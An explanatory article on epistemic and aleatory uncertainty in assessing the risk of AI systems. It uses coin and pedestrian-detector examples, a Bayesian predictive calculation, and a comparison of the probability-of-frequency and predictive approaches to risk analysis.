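# Epistemic and aleatory uncertainty in the risk assessment of AI systems

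## What do epistemic and aleatory uncertainty mean?

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. Aleatory uncertainty is uncertainty that people attribute to randomness or to variation between cases. Engineers adopted the terms for the risk analysis of nuclear plants and large structures, and machine learning researchers, who usually write "aleatoric", adopted them later. Assessing the risk of an AI system involves both kinds, because it means predicting the system's future behavior from a limited record of its past behavior.

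### Risk and performance

A risk assessment of an AI system informs a decision, usually whether to release the system and on what conditions. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, defines it almost the same way, but includes good consequences as well as bad ones. In older fields, risk assessment has a settled form. *Some considerations on the treatment of uncertainties in risk assessment* (Aven and Zio, 2010) breaks it into three questions: which sequences of events turn a hazard into damage, how probable each sequence is, and what its consequences are. Decision-makers then weigh the answers together with social and political values that the technical analysis leaves out. To do this, they need to know both the numbers and the assumptions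 behind them.

"Performance" has a narrower meaning than risk. The EU AI Act defines it as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which includes the specific context and conditions of use. A test score is therefore evidence about performance, but it can mislead. NIST warns that laboratory measurements may differ from the risks that emerge in real-world settings. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview*, a presentation on the agency's AI testing programme, states that good performance does not by itself show how risky a system is. A system can also perform badly without hurting anyone, for example by failing to detect a pedestrian on the far pavement.

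### Two coins

When a coin is known to be fair, uncertainty about how the next toss will land is aleatory, and no record of earlier tosses helps to predict it. If someone has bent the coin, its long-run share of heads, written θ, could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Uncertainty about how a toss will land for a given θ is still aleatory, but an assessor is now also uncertain about θ itself. This second uncertainty is epistemic, and tossing the coin many times and counting the heads will reduce it.

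An assessor with no reason to favour either side will give heads a probability of 1/2 on a single toss of either coin. But the assessor's predictions for 100 tosses will differ between the coins. For the fair coin, the number of heads will fall between 40 and 60 with a probability of about 96%. For the bent coin, an assessor who starts by treating every value of θ as equally likely must also treat every number of heads from 0 to 100 as equally likely.

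An assessor can also learn about the next toss from past flips of the bent coin, but not from those of a coin known to be fair. Cook (2013), in a blog post, imagines twenty flips that all show the same side. The coin may be biased, or it may be fair and have produced a very rare run. An assessor who knew that the coin was fair would still put the probability of heads on the next toss at 1/2. For the bent coin, with the same even starting point as above, twenty heads in a row raise the probability of another head to 21/22.

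Real coin tosses involve both aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. The University of Dundee's teaching page *Example* adds two epistemic uncertainties to the randomness of the toss: whether the person tossing can favour one side, and whether the coin has the same face on both sides. Watching earlier tosses reduces the uncertainty about the person, and turning the coin over removes the uncertainty about its faces.

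### "Reducible" and "irreducible"

Many authors define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more information can reduce, and aleatory uncertainty as the part that it cannot. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026), a review of the risk literature, still uses this definition, as does *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), a widely used survey. The survey compares a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure about the word as about the coin, but can remove the uncertainty about the word by looking it up in a dictionary.

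The gloss is popular partly because it helps an assessor decide what to do. If the main doubt is epistemic, it may be worth delaying the decision to investigate. If a sensor's failure rate is well known and the main doubt is when it will fail, studying it further will help little, and a more reliable sensor will help more. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives roughly this advice in an appendix on types of uncertainty.

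The gloss is disputed as a definition, though, and there are counterexamples in both directions. Some uncertainty looks irreducible until someone measures something new. Hüllermeier and Waegeman raise this doubt about their own criterion. They describe two classes of object that overlap when a learner has one measurement of each object but separate cleanly when it has two. More examples with only the one measurement would not remove the overlap. Similarly, a person and a post may be indistinguishable in a photograph taken at dusk but distinguishable in a thermal image.

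Other uncertainty comes from ignorance, but collecting more of the usual data does not reduce it. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a simple example. A hidden bit, 0 or 1 with equal chances, determines the outcome in one region of inputs. All the training data comes from another region, where outcomes are fair coin flips unrelated to the bit. A learner can collect a million examples there without learning anything about the bit, though one observation from the first region would reveal it. Young concludes that calling uncertainty "reducible" is incomplete without specifying which data an assessor may collect.

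Research can even make an assessor less certain, because better information sometimes reveals sources of uncertainty that nobody had recognised, as the National Academies appendix points out. It is therefore safer to define epistemic uncertainty as coming from missing knowledge and aleatory uncertainty as coming from randomness, and to treat reducibility as a separate question. Assessors still have to decide what counts as random, and some writers doubt that anything is random outside a model.

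### Two readings of probability

People express both kinds of uncertainty as probabilities, but "probability" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A frequency probability is the share of cases in which an event would occur if the situation recurred without end. In this sense, θ is a fact about the bent coin, whether or not anyone knows its value. A knowledge-based probability is an assessor's degree of belief in an event, given stated background knowledge (the data, models and assumptions the assessor relies on). Many books call this kind "subjective". Aven and Zio note that this term makes the assessment sound arbitrary and unscientific, which is why some analysts prefer "judgemental" or "knowledge-based".

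People need a fixed scale to compare their degrees of belief. The older literature used bets. On that scale, a person who gives an event a probability of 0.1 would buy or sell a ticket that pays out if the event occurs for a tenth of the payout. But the price a person accepts may also depend on how they value money and risk. Many analysts therefore compare the event to a draw from an urn. A person who gives an event a probability of 0.1 is as unsure of it as they would be of drawing one particular ball at random from an urn that holds ten.

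A coin flip shows the difference between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Scientific American's *The Problem with Failing to Admit We Don’t Know* describes asking people for the probability of heads before a fair coin is flipped, after it is flipped and covered, and again after the questioner has peeked at it without showing anyone else. Most people answer 50–50 each time, with growing reluctance. Before the flip, the uncertainty is aleatory. Afterwards, the coin already shows one side, so the uncertainty about it is epistemic, even though the long-run frequency of heads in such tosses is still 1/2. After the peek, the knowledge-based probability of heads is either 0 or 1 for the questioner and still 1/2 for everyone else. Both answers are correct given what each knows. For people who haven't seen the coin, the change from aleatory to epistemic uncertainty need not affect their decisions.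 The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, from a review of earthquake risk methods, notes that a rational person would accept the same bets after the flip as before it.

Statisticians disagree about whether to use knowledge-based probabilities for a quantity such as θ. In frequentist statistics, θ is an unknown constant with no probability distribution, and the analyst reports an estimate with a confidence interval. In Bayesian statistics, the analyst describes what is known about θ with a distribution and updates it after observing more tosses. Aven and Zio observe that risk analysts typically use frequentist methods when they have a lot of relevant data, and that Bayesian methods also work when data are scarce. A Bayesian analyst who assigns a degree of belief to an unknown frequency uses both readings of probability in one calculation. Risk analysts call this approach "probability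 of frequency".

### Parameters and observable quantities

The bent coin's θ is a parameter, a quantity in a probability model that people can estimate but cannot directly observe. Observing θ would take infinitely many tosses. The number of heads in the next 100 tosses is an observable quantity, which means that people can in principle learn its true value later by counting.

Ignoring this difference makes it unclear what an assessor is unsure of. Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow an example from weather forecasting. One forecaster is very certain that the chance of rain tomorrow is 50%. Another estimates it at 20% from little data. Both are unsure whether it will rain, which they can observe. Only the second is also unsure about the chance itself, and tomorrow's weather will not reveal it, because a single wet day is compatible with either figure.

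A risk assessment must use what is known about parameters to predict observable events, because events are what harm people. In the Bayesian method Aven and Zio describe, the analyst first chooses a probability model for the variation between cases, such as variation in the lifetimes of pumps of one type. The analyst then describes what they know about the model's parameters with a second distribution, and updates it with new data. Averaging the model over that second distribution gives a predictive distribution, which is a probability distribution over a future observable quantity that includes uncertainty about the parameters. The even spread over 0 to 100 heads for the bent coin was an example.

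### Nuclear plants, waste and structures

The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty comes from industries whose worst accidents are too rare for their probability to be estimated by counting them. Designers of hazardous plants traditionally picked the worst accidents they found credible and built barriers against those. According to Aven and Zio, the choice of a "worst" case was partly arbitrary and could burden an industry with precautions against very unlikely events. The growth of nuclear power and of aerospace investment in the 1960s led analysts to estimate probabilities for the whole range of accident sequences instead. According to a National Academies chapter on rare events, this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, came to public attention with the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which Norman Rasmussen directed for the US nuclear regulator. The first full-scale assessment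 of a nuclear power installation showed that the accidents designers had planned for did not necessarily contribute most to the risk.

The 2023 National Academies appendix cites a 1990 paper by George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer, for the two types of uncertainty. The appendix traces "aleatory" to the Latin *alea*, a dice game, and "epistemic" to the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. Its main example is a detector that sometimes gives a false alarm of an attack. Analysts may be unsure of the rate of false alarms, which is epistemic uncertainty, and experiments can improve their estimate. Even with a good estimate, whether a false alarm will occur on a given day remains random, which is aleatory uncertainty.

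By the mid-1990s, analysts were building this distinction into large studies. The 1996 safety assessment of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a US repository for nuclear waste, had to cover 10,000 years. According to *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment*, the analysts treated the disruptions that might strike the site over that period as aleatory, and their imprecise knowledge of many model inputs as epistemic. A committee on earthquake hazard adopted the same split, though the National Academies panel that reviewed its work found the classification ambiguous. A 1996 paper by Stephen Hora became a standard reference for machine learning, and Verbeke, Baesens and colleagues still credit it with the distinction in *AI for Business* (2025).

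Structural engineers use the terms in much the same way. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, assign aleatory uncertainty to the structure and epistemic uncertainty to the observer who analyses it. In their simplest example, a structure fails when the load on it exceeds its strength. Both are normally distributed, strength with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and load with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. If those four parameters are exactly right, the probability of failure is about 0.0027, and the only remaining uncertainty is aleatory. But engineers almost never know such parameters exactly, so the failure probability depends on uncertain values. Li and colleagues complain that many authors still confuse the two kinds of uncertainty when they calculate it.

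### A pedestrian detector

A hypothetical case from AI has the same structure. A pedestrian detector is a program that finds people in the images from a car's camera. One such detector missed 12 of 1,000 pedestrians in testing. The person who must approve it wants to know how many it will miss of the 10,000 it will encounter in use.

That number is an observable quantity, but someone would have to check the footage by other means to find it, because the detector doesn't record the people it misses. The 12 misses in testing have already been observed. A long-run miss rate, which is a parameter, links the two numbers. The test results are evidence about that rate but don't determine it, since another 1,000 pedestrians from the same test conditions might well have produced 9 misses or 16.

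| What is unknown | What sort of thing it is | Kind of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the 10,000 the detector will miss, if the long-run miss rate in use were known | Observable quantity | Aleatory |
| The long-run miss rate under test conditions | Parameter | Epistemic |
| How far the miss rate in use differs from the rate under test conditions | Difference between two parameters | Epistemic |
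| Whether a single rate describes all encounters, and whether misses occur independently | Assumptions of the model | Epistemic |

A larger test of the same kind would reduce uncertainty about the miss rate under test conditions, but it would do little to reduce uncertainty about the miss rate on the streets. If the test took place in daylight and the car will also drive at night, there is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which people use it. Testing with ten thousand more pedestrians in daylight would leave the night-time miss rate about as uncertain as before, which is a practical example of Young's point. A modest number of tests after dark would reduce that uncertainty much more.

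The assumptions about the model are easier to overlook because no one has to estimate them as a number. The detector may miss children more often than adults, in which case the overall rate depends on how many children walk along the route. Misses may also come in clusters, for instance when low sun blinds the camera for a whole street. When an assessor says that the detector will probably miss fewer than some number of the 10,000, this is a knowledge-based probability, and the background knowledge it depends on includes these assumptions.

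## Is randomness a property of the AI system or of the model that describes it?

Someone who knew a pedestrian detector's exact miss rate would still not know which pedestrians it will miss. Risk analysts call this remaining uncertainty aleatory, but they disagree about where it comes from. Some hold that it is a property of the detector and the streets where it operates, and that no amount of study would remove it. Others hold that it depends on what the analyst's model leaves out.

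### Variation in the world

Many engineers consider randomness a property of the thing they study. Kutej and Rass describe aleatory uncertainty as variation that would remain even with perfect knowledge. A report from PNNL, a US national laboratory, on extending the life of nuclear plants describes a similar view as the general consensus in probabilistic risk assessment.

Li and colleagues give the example of wind loads on a building. Engineers treat the wind itself as random, but they estimate the long-term statistics of these loads from limited past records. Li and colleagues write that "we are looking with imperfect glasses at a random reality".

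In *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, an email exchange among risk analysts, Kaizer (2020) says that a die, like the bent coin, has a true probability for each outcome. In this account, aleatory uncertainty measures the variability that those true probabilities describe, while epistemic uncertainty measures the gap between them and an analyst's guess.

### Variation in the model

In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote their remark that the terms have an unambiguous meaning only within a particular model, so the same uncertainty may be aleatory in one model and epistemic in another.

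Coin tosses show why somemight attribute randomness to the model rather than the system. Most people treat a toss as random, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, as Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues point out in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025). *Multilevel Bayesian Parameter Estimation in the Presence of Model Inadequacy* (2017) goes further and treats all uncertainty as epistemic and randomness as only a way to express a lack of knowledge. It raises one possible exception, quantum mechanics, where the uncertainty principle may set a hard limit on what anyone can know.

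The National Academies panel on earthquake risk found that the split between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty can depend heavily on the choice of model. One analyst may treat future earthquakes as random events with a constant average rate across a region. Another may model separate faults, each with an uncertain location, orientation and state of stress. Because geologists know little about such faults, both analysts will estimate about the same average hazard, but the second will label far more of the uncertainty epistemic. The panel therefore called the classification ambiguous, unless one accepts that all uncertainty is epistemic.

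This ambiguity can affect decisions. Earthquake analysts often calculate a separate hazard curve for each set of assumptions and then report the mean or the median of those curves. Relabelling epistemic uncertainty as aleatory, or the reverse, changes the median but leaves the mean almost unchanged. Anyone who designs a building to the median therefore relies on a partly arbitrary modelling choice.

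Some engineers who work on AI also treat randomness as a property of the model. Gansch and Adee, researchers at Bosch, propose a classification for automated driving in which aleatory uncertainty is inherent to probabilistic models and epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about their parameters. They add a third kind, "ontological" uncertainty, for what the model leaves out.

An assessor can use Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition without deciding whether the world is deterministic. The drawback is that the choice between "aleatory" and "epistemic" then depends on the assessor's budget and imagination. For example, an assessor who never thinks of recording the light level will call its effects random.

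### Day and night

Imagine that the test of 1,000 pedestrians took place partly after dark. The detector missed 8 of the 200 pedestrians it encountered at night, or 4%, and 4 of the 800 it encountered by day, or 0.5%. For now, take these to be the true long-run rates. If a fifth of encounters in use also occur at night, the overall miss rate is

0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1.2%.

An assessor who sees only the total would expect 120 misses in 10,000 encounters, wherever and whenever the car drives. One who has recorded the light level knows that the detector is eight times as likely to miss a pedestrian at night as by day. If a share *s* of encounters occurs at night, the expected number of misses in 10,000 is 50 + 350*s*. That gives 120 for the mix in the test, 50 for a car that drives only by day and 400 for one that drives only at night.

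The detector stayed the same when the assessor recorded the light level, but the recording explained part of what had looked like chance. Statisticians call such a recorded condition a covariate. Ullrika Sahlin, who took part in the exchange with Kaizer, used covariates to argue that the amount of variability depends on how analysts choose to model it.

Knowing the light level does little to predict whether the detector will miss a given pedestrian, since even at night the detector finds 96 of every 100. Light level accounts for less than 2% of the variance in that outcome, but it matters far more for predicting the total number of misses when the conditions of use change.

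Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that describing each case in more detail reduces aleatory uncertainty but increases epistemic uncertainty, because a more detailed model is harder to fit and needs more data. For example, the overall miss rate, estimated from 1,000 pedestrians, has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, while the night rate, estimated from only 200, has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

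### Errors that components share

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen also warn that missing knowledge can make random events depend on one another, and that an analyst who misjudges whether the uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic may overlook this dependence. They show this with two examples, one about systems and one about reliability over time. The same two problems arise with the pedestrian detector.

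An assessor doesn't know whether a car's owner will drive only at night or only by day, and gives night driving a probability of 20%. The expected number of misses in 10,000 encounters is 0.2 × 400 + 0.8 × 50 = 120, the same as for a car with mixed use. For the car with mixed use, the total will usually fall between about 100 and 140. For the other car, it will be near 400 if the owner drives at night and near 50 if the owner drives by day. If the approval allows at most 200 misses, the car with mixed use will almost certainly stay within the limit, while the other has a 20% chance of exceeding it.

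Misses by that second car are not independent for the assessor. Several early misses would suggest that the owner drives at night and that many more misses will follow. An analyst who treated the 1.2% as pure chance in every encounter would get the average number of misses right but badly underestimate the spread.

The same mistake makes backup components seem more effective than they are. Suppose the car has a second detector with the same miss rates, and that at any given light level the two detectors miss pedestrians independently. Multiplying 1.2% by 1.2% gives a rate of about 1.4 in 10,000 encounters for both missing the same pedestrian. The correct figure is 0.2 × (4%)² + 0.8 × (0.5%)², or 3.4 in 10,000, because both detectors miss more pedestrians in the dark. If the developers trained both on the same images, the detectors may share other weaknesses, which would raise the figure.

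### What is random in a trained network?

Once a trained neural network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stop changing, the same image produces the same output. Parallel hardware can cause slight differences by adding numbers in a different order, which changes how they are rounded. An ordinary detector does not use chance to decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, so the randomness in its miss rate must come from somewhere else.

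Most of it comes from the inputs. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, recommend treating a trained network as a fixed function and asking how uncertainty about the data passes through it. For the pedestrian detector, let *f*(*x*) be the score it computes for an image *x*, and let it report a pedestrian when the score exceeds a threshold *c*. Then

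miss rate = ∫ 1[*f*(*x*) ≤ *c*] *p*(*x* | pedestrian) d*x*.

The term 1[*f*(*x*) ≤ *c*] equals 1 for images in which the detector misses the pedestrian and 0 for the rest. The only probability on the right-hand side is *p*(*x* | pedestrian), the distribution of images that contain a pedestrian. A fixed detector therefore has a set of images on which it fails, but it has a miss rate only relative to some source of images. Once someone specifies that source, such as one city's streets at night, the miss rate is a fact that the assessor can get wrong.

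The correct answer for an input can vary. Two people who label training images may disagree about whether a blurred shape is a pedestrian, though recording who labelled each image might explain some of the disagreement. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) defines aleatory uncertainty through a probability model that relates inputs to outputs, separately from any particular network. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe an idealised method called version space learning, in which the correct answers never vary. Because every input has exactly one correct output and the training data contain no errors, the learner can discard any hypothesis that makes a single mistake, and all the remaining uncertainty is epistemic.

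A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a sampling program then picks one in a way that looks random. The program normally uses a pseudo-random number generator, which produces a sequence of numbers fully determined by a starting number, the seed. SimTK's *Aleatory*, a glossary entry on a website for simulation software, applies the term to using such generators to produce a simulation's inputs. But repeating the same calculation with the same weights, prompt and seed will produce the same text. Under Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition, the sampling is aleatory for an assessor who cannot know which seeds future users will get, but not for an engineer who has the seed and is replaying a conversation.

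Fixing the seed makes a system repeatable but not more accurate. Suppose a language model answers a certain question wrongly in 30% of samples. If 1,000 people ask it with different seeds, about 300 will get a wrong answer. If the developer fixes one seed for everyone, either all 1,000 will get a wrong answer or none will. An assessor who doesn't know which answer the seed produces will still expect 300 errors on average, but the errors now occur together, as they did for the car with the unknown owner.

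Users vary too, and a system can sometimes ask them what they want. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give the example of a request to write a post announcing a new postdoctoral position, which does not specify the length, tone or audience. They define epistemic uncertainty as whatever an experiment can reduce, and they count a clarifying question as an experiment. The boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty therefore depends on which experiments are available. They criticise a 2024 method by Hou and colleagues for labelling this uncertainty aleatoric while proposing to reduce it by asking the user.

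An assessor therefore has to specify what varies and what stays fixed. To approve one version of the detector, the assessor can treat the weights as fixed and the street scenes as varying. If the manufacturer will retrain the detector every month, the weights vary too, and a test of the current version covers only one set of them. Duarte and colleagues regard variation from training as different in nature from uncertainty about the data, and advise keeping the two separate.

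### Loose definitions

Analysts who don't specify what varies can easily misunderstand each other. Kaizer argued that each sensor has a true aleatory uncertainty, which engineers can lower only by replacing the sensor. Scott Ferson, another analyst in the exchange, objected that the aleatory uncertainty belongs to the population the sensor measures. Noise that a sensor adds to its readings obscures a true value, and averaging repeated readings reduces that noise, so Ferson counted it as epistemic.

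Ferson then saw a problem with his own position. Repeated readings of a single fixed object do vary, so the noise is aleatory relative to that set of readings, even if it is epistemic relative to the population of objects. He compared separating the two kinds in fine detail to "dividing ice from snow". Similarly, when a car's camera takes ten pictures of one pedestrian in a dark coat, the camera's noise varies between pictures but the coat does not. Across many pedestrians, the coats vary too.

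When Sahlin suggested letting assessors use any method they can justify, Ferson replied that some methods are simply wrong. One mistake he had in mind is describing ignorance as if it were variation. If an assessor knows nothing about what share of a car's driving will be at night, the expected number of misses could be anything from 50 to 400. Treating every share as equally likely gives an average of 225, but that number comes from the assumption, not from evidence about the car. Ferson would report the range. He acknowledged that Bayesians also distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, though they would describe both with probability distributions. In his view, the labels matter less than whether anyone can reduce the uncertainty, how to model it, and whether it is legitimate to mix it with other kinds.

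Duarte and colleagues note that particle physicists, who tend to think in terms of "statistical" and "systematic" uncertainty, may find it backwards to call aleatory uncertainty irreducible and epistemic uncertainty reducible. In an experiment with a fixed design, collecting more data reduces the statistical uncertainty but not the systematic uncertainty, for example from an imperfect simulation of the instrument. Risk analysts are instead thinking of cases where they collect new types of data to improve the model.

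Both descriptions are accurate. Testing the detector on a hundred times as many pedestrians would make the standard error of its estimated miss rate ten times smaller, but it would not make the next encounter easier to predict or correct a flaw in how the test team counted misses.

"Model" is ambiguous too. Physicists usually mean a description of the physical process and the instrument, while machine learning researchers usually mean the trained network. In machine learning, epistemic uncertainty therefore often means uncertainty about the network's weights, which has little to do with what physicists call systematic uncertainty. The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* finds that even within machine learning, some popular definitions of aleatory and epistemic uncertainty directly contradict each other.

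### Where more data would help

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen still recommend keeping the distinction on pragmatic grounds, because within a given model it helps an analyst identify which uncertainties further work could reduce.

For a car that will drive only at night, an assessor who knew that the miss rate was exactly 4% would expect 400 misses in 10,000 encounters, with a standard deviation of about 20. But the 4% is an estimate from 200 pedestrians, and its standard error corresponds to about 140 misses. Testing 1,000 more pedestrians at night would cut that error to less than 60 misses, while testing them by day would not reduce it. Neither test would remove the random variation of about 20, but a better camera might reduce it by lowering the miss rate.

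The National Academies panel on earthquake risk agreed that estimates of epistemic uncertainty help analysts decide where to seek more information, though it thought rough calculations with extreme assumptions might be enough for this. It was less convinced that decision-makers need epistemic and aleatory uncertainty separated in the final results. The panel advised basing decisions on the mean hazard alone if nobody expects to learn much more during a project's lifetime. If new knowledge could change that mean, decisions should allow for the possibility, because strengthening a building after the estimated hazard rises is expensive, while the owner gains little if the estimate falls.

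Approving a pedestrian detector can have the same lopsided costs. The car with mixed use and the car with the unknown owner each have an expected total of 120 misses. If the manufacturer learned that the second car's owner drives at night, the figure would rise to 400, which might force a recall. If it learned that the owner drives by day, the figure would fall to 50, which would save it little. The manufacturer therefore has a reason to ask the owner before the sale.

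## How is uncertainty expressed in quantities that can be observed?

Risk analysts disagree about whether an assessment should describe the pedestrian detector's long-run miss rate or the number of pedestrians it will miss in its next 10,000 encounters. Some assume that a true long-run rate exists and use a probability distribution to express their uncertainty about it. Others, in what they call the predictive approach, assign probabilities directly to the number of misses.

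### The probability of a frequency

Kaplan and Garrick (1981) developed the probability-of-frequency approach in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They distinguished two meanings of probability, using "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, even imagined ones, and "probability" for a state of knowledge.

Kaplan and Garrick compared two questions about a coin: how probable heads is on the next toss, and what percentage of 10,000 future tosses will be heads. The answer to the first is a single number, while the second calls for a curve that spreads probability over all the possible percentages. Averaging those percentages, each weighted by its probability, gives the probability of heads on the next toss. That number isn't enough to recover the curve, so they considered the curve the fuller answer.

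Risk analysts face the awkward question of how confident they are in their own probabilities. To answer it, Kaplan and Garrick imagined running a plant many times over and recording how often each accident scenario occurred. Since nobody has done this, the analyst doesn't know the frequencies and gives each one a probability distribution. The analyst can then say with 90% confidence, for example, that accidents above a certain level of damage occur no more often than a stated frequency.

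An assessor can obtain these distributions using Bayes' theorem. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, an analyst wants to know how often the turbine at one power plant will trip, or shut itself down. The analyst starts with a distribution based on engineering knowledge and the records of similar plants, called the prior, and updates it with the plant's own record. An assessor of the pedestrian detector could likewise start from the records of similar detectors, although the calculation below uses a prior based on much less information.

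### Ten thousand pedestrians

Let θ be the detector's long-run miss rate. A uniform prior treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For a given θ, the probability of a test with 12 misses and 988 detections is proportional to θ¹²(1 − θ)⁹⁸⁸. Multiplying this by the flat prior leaves its shape unchanged, and the shape is that of a standard distribution:

θ ~ Beta(13, 989).

The posterior distribution for the miss rate has a mean of 13/1,002, or about 1.3%, and a standard deviation of about 0.36 percentage points. The mean is slightly above the 1.2% observed in the test because a uniform prior has the same effect as adding one miss and one detection to the record.

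For a given θ, the number of misses *X* in the next *n* encounters follows a binomial distribution, with mean *n*θ and variance *n*θ(1 − θ). Averaging this distribution over the possible values of θ gives the predictive distribution. For 10,000 encounters, it has a mean of about 130 misses and a standard deviation of about 37. The number of misses has a roughly 90% probability of being between about 75 and 195. An assessor who knew the rate was exactly 1.3% would also expect 130 misses, but with a standard deviation of only about 11.

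The uniform prior poorly describes what anyone believes about a pedestrian detector, because it makes a miss rate above 50% as likely as one below it. This hardly matters after a test on 1,000 pedestrians. A common alternative prior, which adds half a miss and half a detection instead of one of each, lowers the expected number of misses in 10,000 from 130 to about 125. The choice of prior would matter much more if the detector had been tested on only ten pedestrians and found them all, because the uniform prior would then lead the assessor to expect more than 800 misses in 10,000.

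### How much of the spread is epistemic?

The variance of *X* has two parts:

Var(*X*) = E[Var(*X* | θ)] + Var(E[*X* | θ]).

The part E[Var(*X* | θ)] is the average variance that would remain if the assessor knew θ, so it is aleatory. The part Var(E[*X* | θ]) measures how much the expected number of misses changes across the plausible values of θ, so it is epistemic. Let μ be the mean of the Beta distribution and let *s* be the sum of its two parameters, here 13 + 989 = 1,002. Then

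aleatory part = *n* μ(1 − μ) × *s*/(*s* + 1)

epistemic part = *n*² μ(1 − μ) × 1/(*s* + 1).

When the assessor divides the epistemic part by the total, the terms in μ and the *s* + 1 cancel, which leaves

epistemic share = *n*/(*n* + *s*).

For 10,000 encounters, the epistemic share is 10,000/11,002, or about 91%. For the next encounter, it is 1/1,003, or about 0.1%. The detector, the test and the assessor's knowledge are the same in both cases. The share differs because random variation partly cancels out over many encounters, while an error in the estimated miss rate shifts the expected result of every encounter in the same direction. The aleatory standard deviation therefore grows in proportion to the square root of the number of encounters, *n*, while the epistemic standard deviation grows in proportion to *n*.

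A larger test reduces the epistemic share. If the detector had missed 120 pedestrians in a test of 10,000, *s* would be 10,002, and the share for the next 10,000 encounters would fall to about 50%. The standard deviation would fall from about 37 misses to about 15.

| Future encounters | Epistemic share after 12 misses in 1,000 | Epistemic share after 120 misses in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
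| 100 | 9% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99% |

Calling the uncertainty about a detector "mostly epistemic" therefore makes no sense without naming the quantity to be predicted. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen tied the split between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty to the choice of model, but here the model stays the same and the epistemic share still ranges from almost none to almost all of the uncertainty, depending on the quantity.

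Kaplan and Garrick did not always use frequencies that can be observed. In their coin example, the unknown frequency is a percentage of 10,000 tosses, which someone could count. In their turbine example, it is an average over millions of years of operation, too long for anyone to observe. Over 10,000 encounters, the detector's observed share of misses has a standard deviation of 0.37 percentage points, close to the 0.36 for its long-run rate. Over 100 encounters, the observed share has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, more than three times that of the long-run rate.

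The calculation assumes that encounters are independent once θ is fixed. Suppose instead that pedestrians always walk in pairs and the detector misses either both or neither. The test then amounts to 500 trials with 6 failures, and the standard deviation for the next 10,000 pedestrians rises from about 37 to about 55. The epistemic share stays at 91%, so checking it would not reveal that the independence assumption was wrong.

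The calculation also assumes that conditions in use match those in the test. At the night miss rate used earlier, a car that drives only at night would miss about 400 pedestrians in 10,000, far above the interval of 75 to 195. The variance formula doesn't include uncertainty about either assumption.

### Assigning probabilities directly

In the predictive approach, probabilities express uncertainty about future values of observable quantities, such as the number of deaths or the amount of money lost in a given period. *Quantifying uncertainty under a predictive, epistemic approach to risk analysis* (Apeland, Aven and Nilsen, 2002) gave guidance on how to assign these probabilities using expert judgement, historical data and models. Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger in Norway, has been a leading defender of the approach.

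Aven and Eidesen, in *A predictive Bayesian approach to risk analysis in health care*, object to the probability-of-frequency approach because it directs attention to "fictional parameters". To define the failure rate of a surgical operation, an analyst has to imagine an infinite population of similar operations. Aven and Eidesen ask what "similar" means, and whether it includes operations in other hospitals or countries, or operations that follow different procedures. In their view, analysts who invent such a rate create an uncertainty that the system under study doesn't have, and then focus the analysis on it. A full study may need hundreds of distributions over parameters and produce intervals too wide to support a decision.

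The same complaint applies to the detector's long-run miss rate, which is defined over an endless series of similar encounters. Someone has to decide whether encounters in rain, with a new camera lens or in another city still count as similar. The number of misses in the next 10,000 encounters can be defined without such a series, although the assessor must still specify the cars and the period.

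Aven and Eidesen illustrate a predictive assessment with a patient choosing between two treatments. For the established treatment, experts predict success for 90 of 100 patients at the hospital, with a 90% interval from 85 to 95. For a newer treatment, they predict 95 successes, with an interval from 70 to 99. They put this patient's probability of success at 90% with the established treatment and 97% with the newer one. The patient can see that the newer treatment looks better and that doctors have less experience with it.

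An assessor of the detector would, in much the same way, define the quantity, gather the test record and other relevant evidence, predict the quantity's value, and state an interval with a probability. The Beta calculation is one way to get the interval. Aven (2010) accepts probability models as tools here if the analyst can justify them and doesn't treat the estimated parameters as the end product. An assessor who suspects that the streets will be harder than the test may also widen the interval by judgement.

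All the uncertainty in such a prediction is epistemic, because the predicted number will have one definite value. The split into 91% and 9% arises only if the assessor reintroduces a miss rate.

### Can a probability be uncertain?

In the predictive approach, it is a mistake to say that an assessor is uncertain about a probability, because a knowledge-based probability has no true value for the assessor to be wrong about. Aven writes this probability as P(*A* | *K*), the probability of event *A* given background knowledge *K*. Analysts who use the probability-of-frequency approach often say that they are uncertain about a probability, but they mean an unknown frequency.

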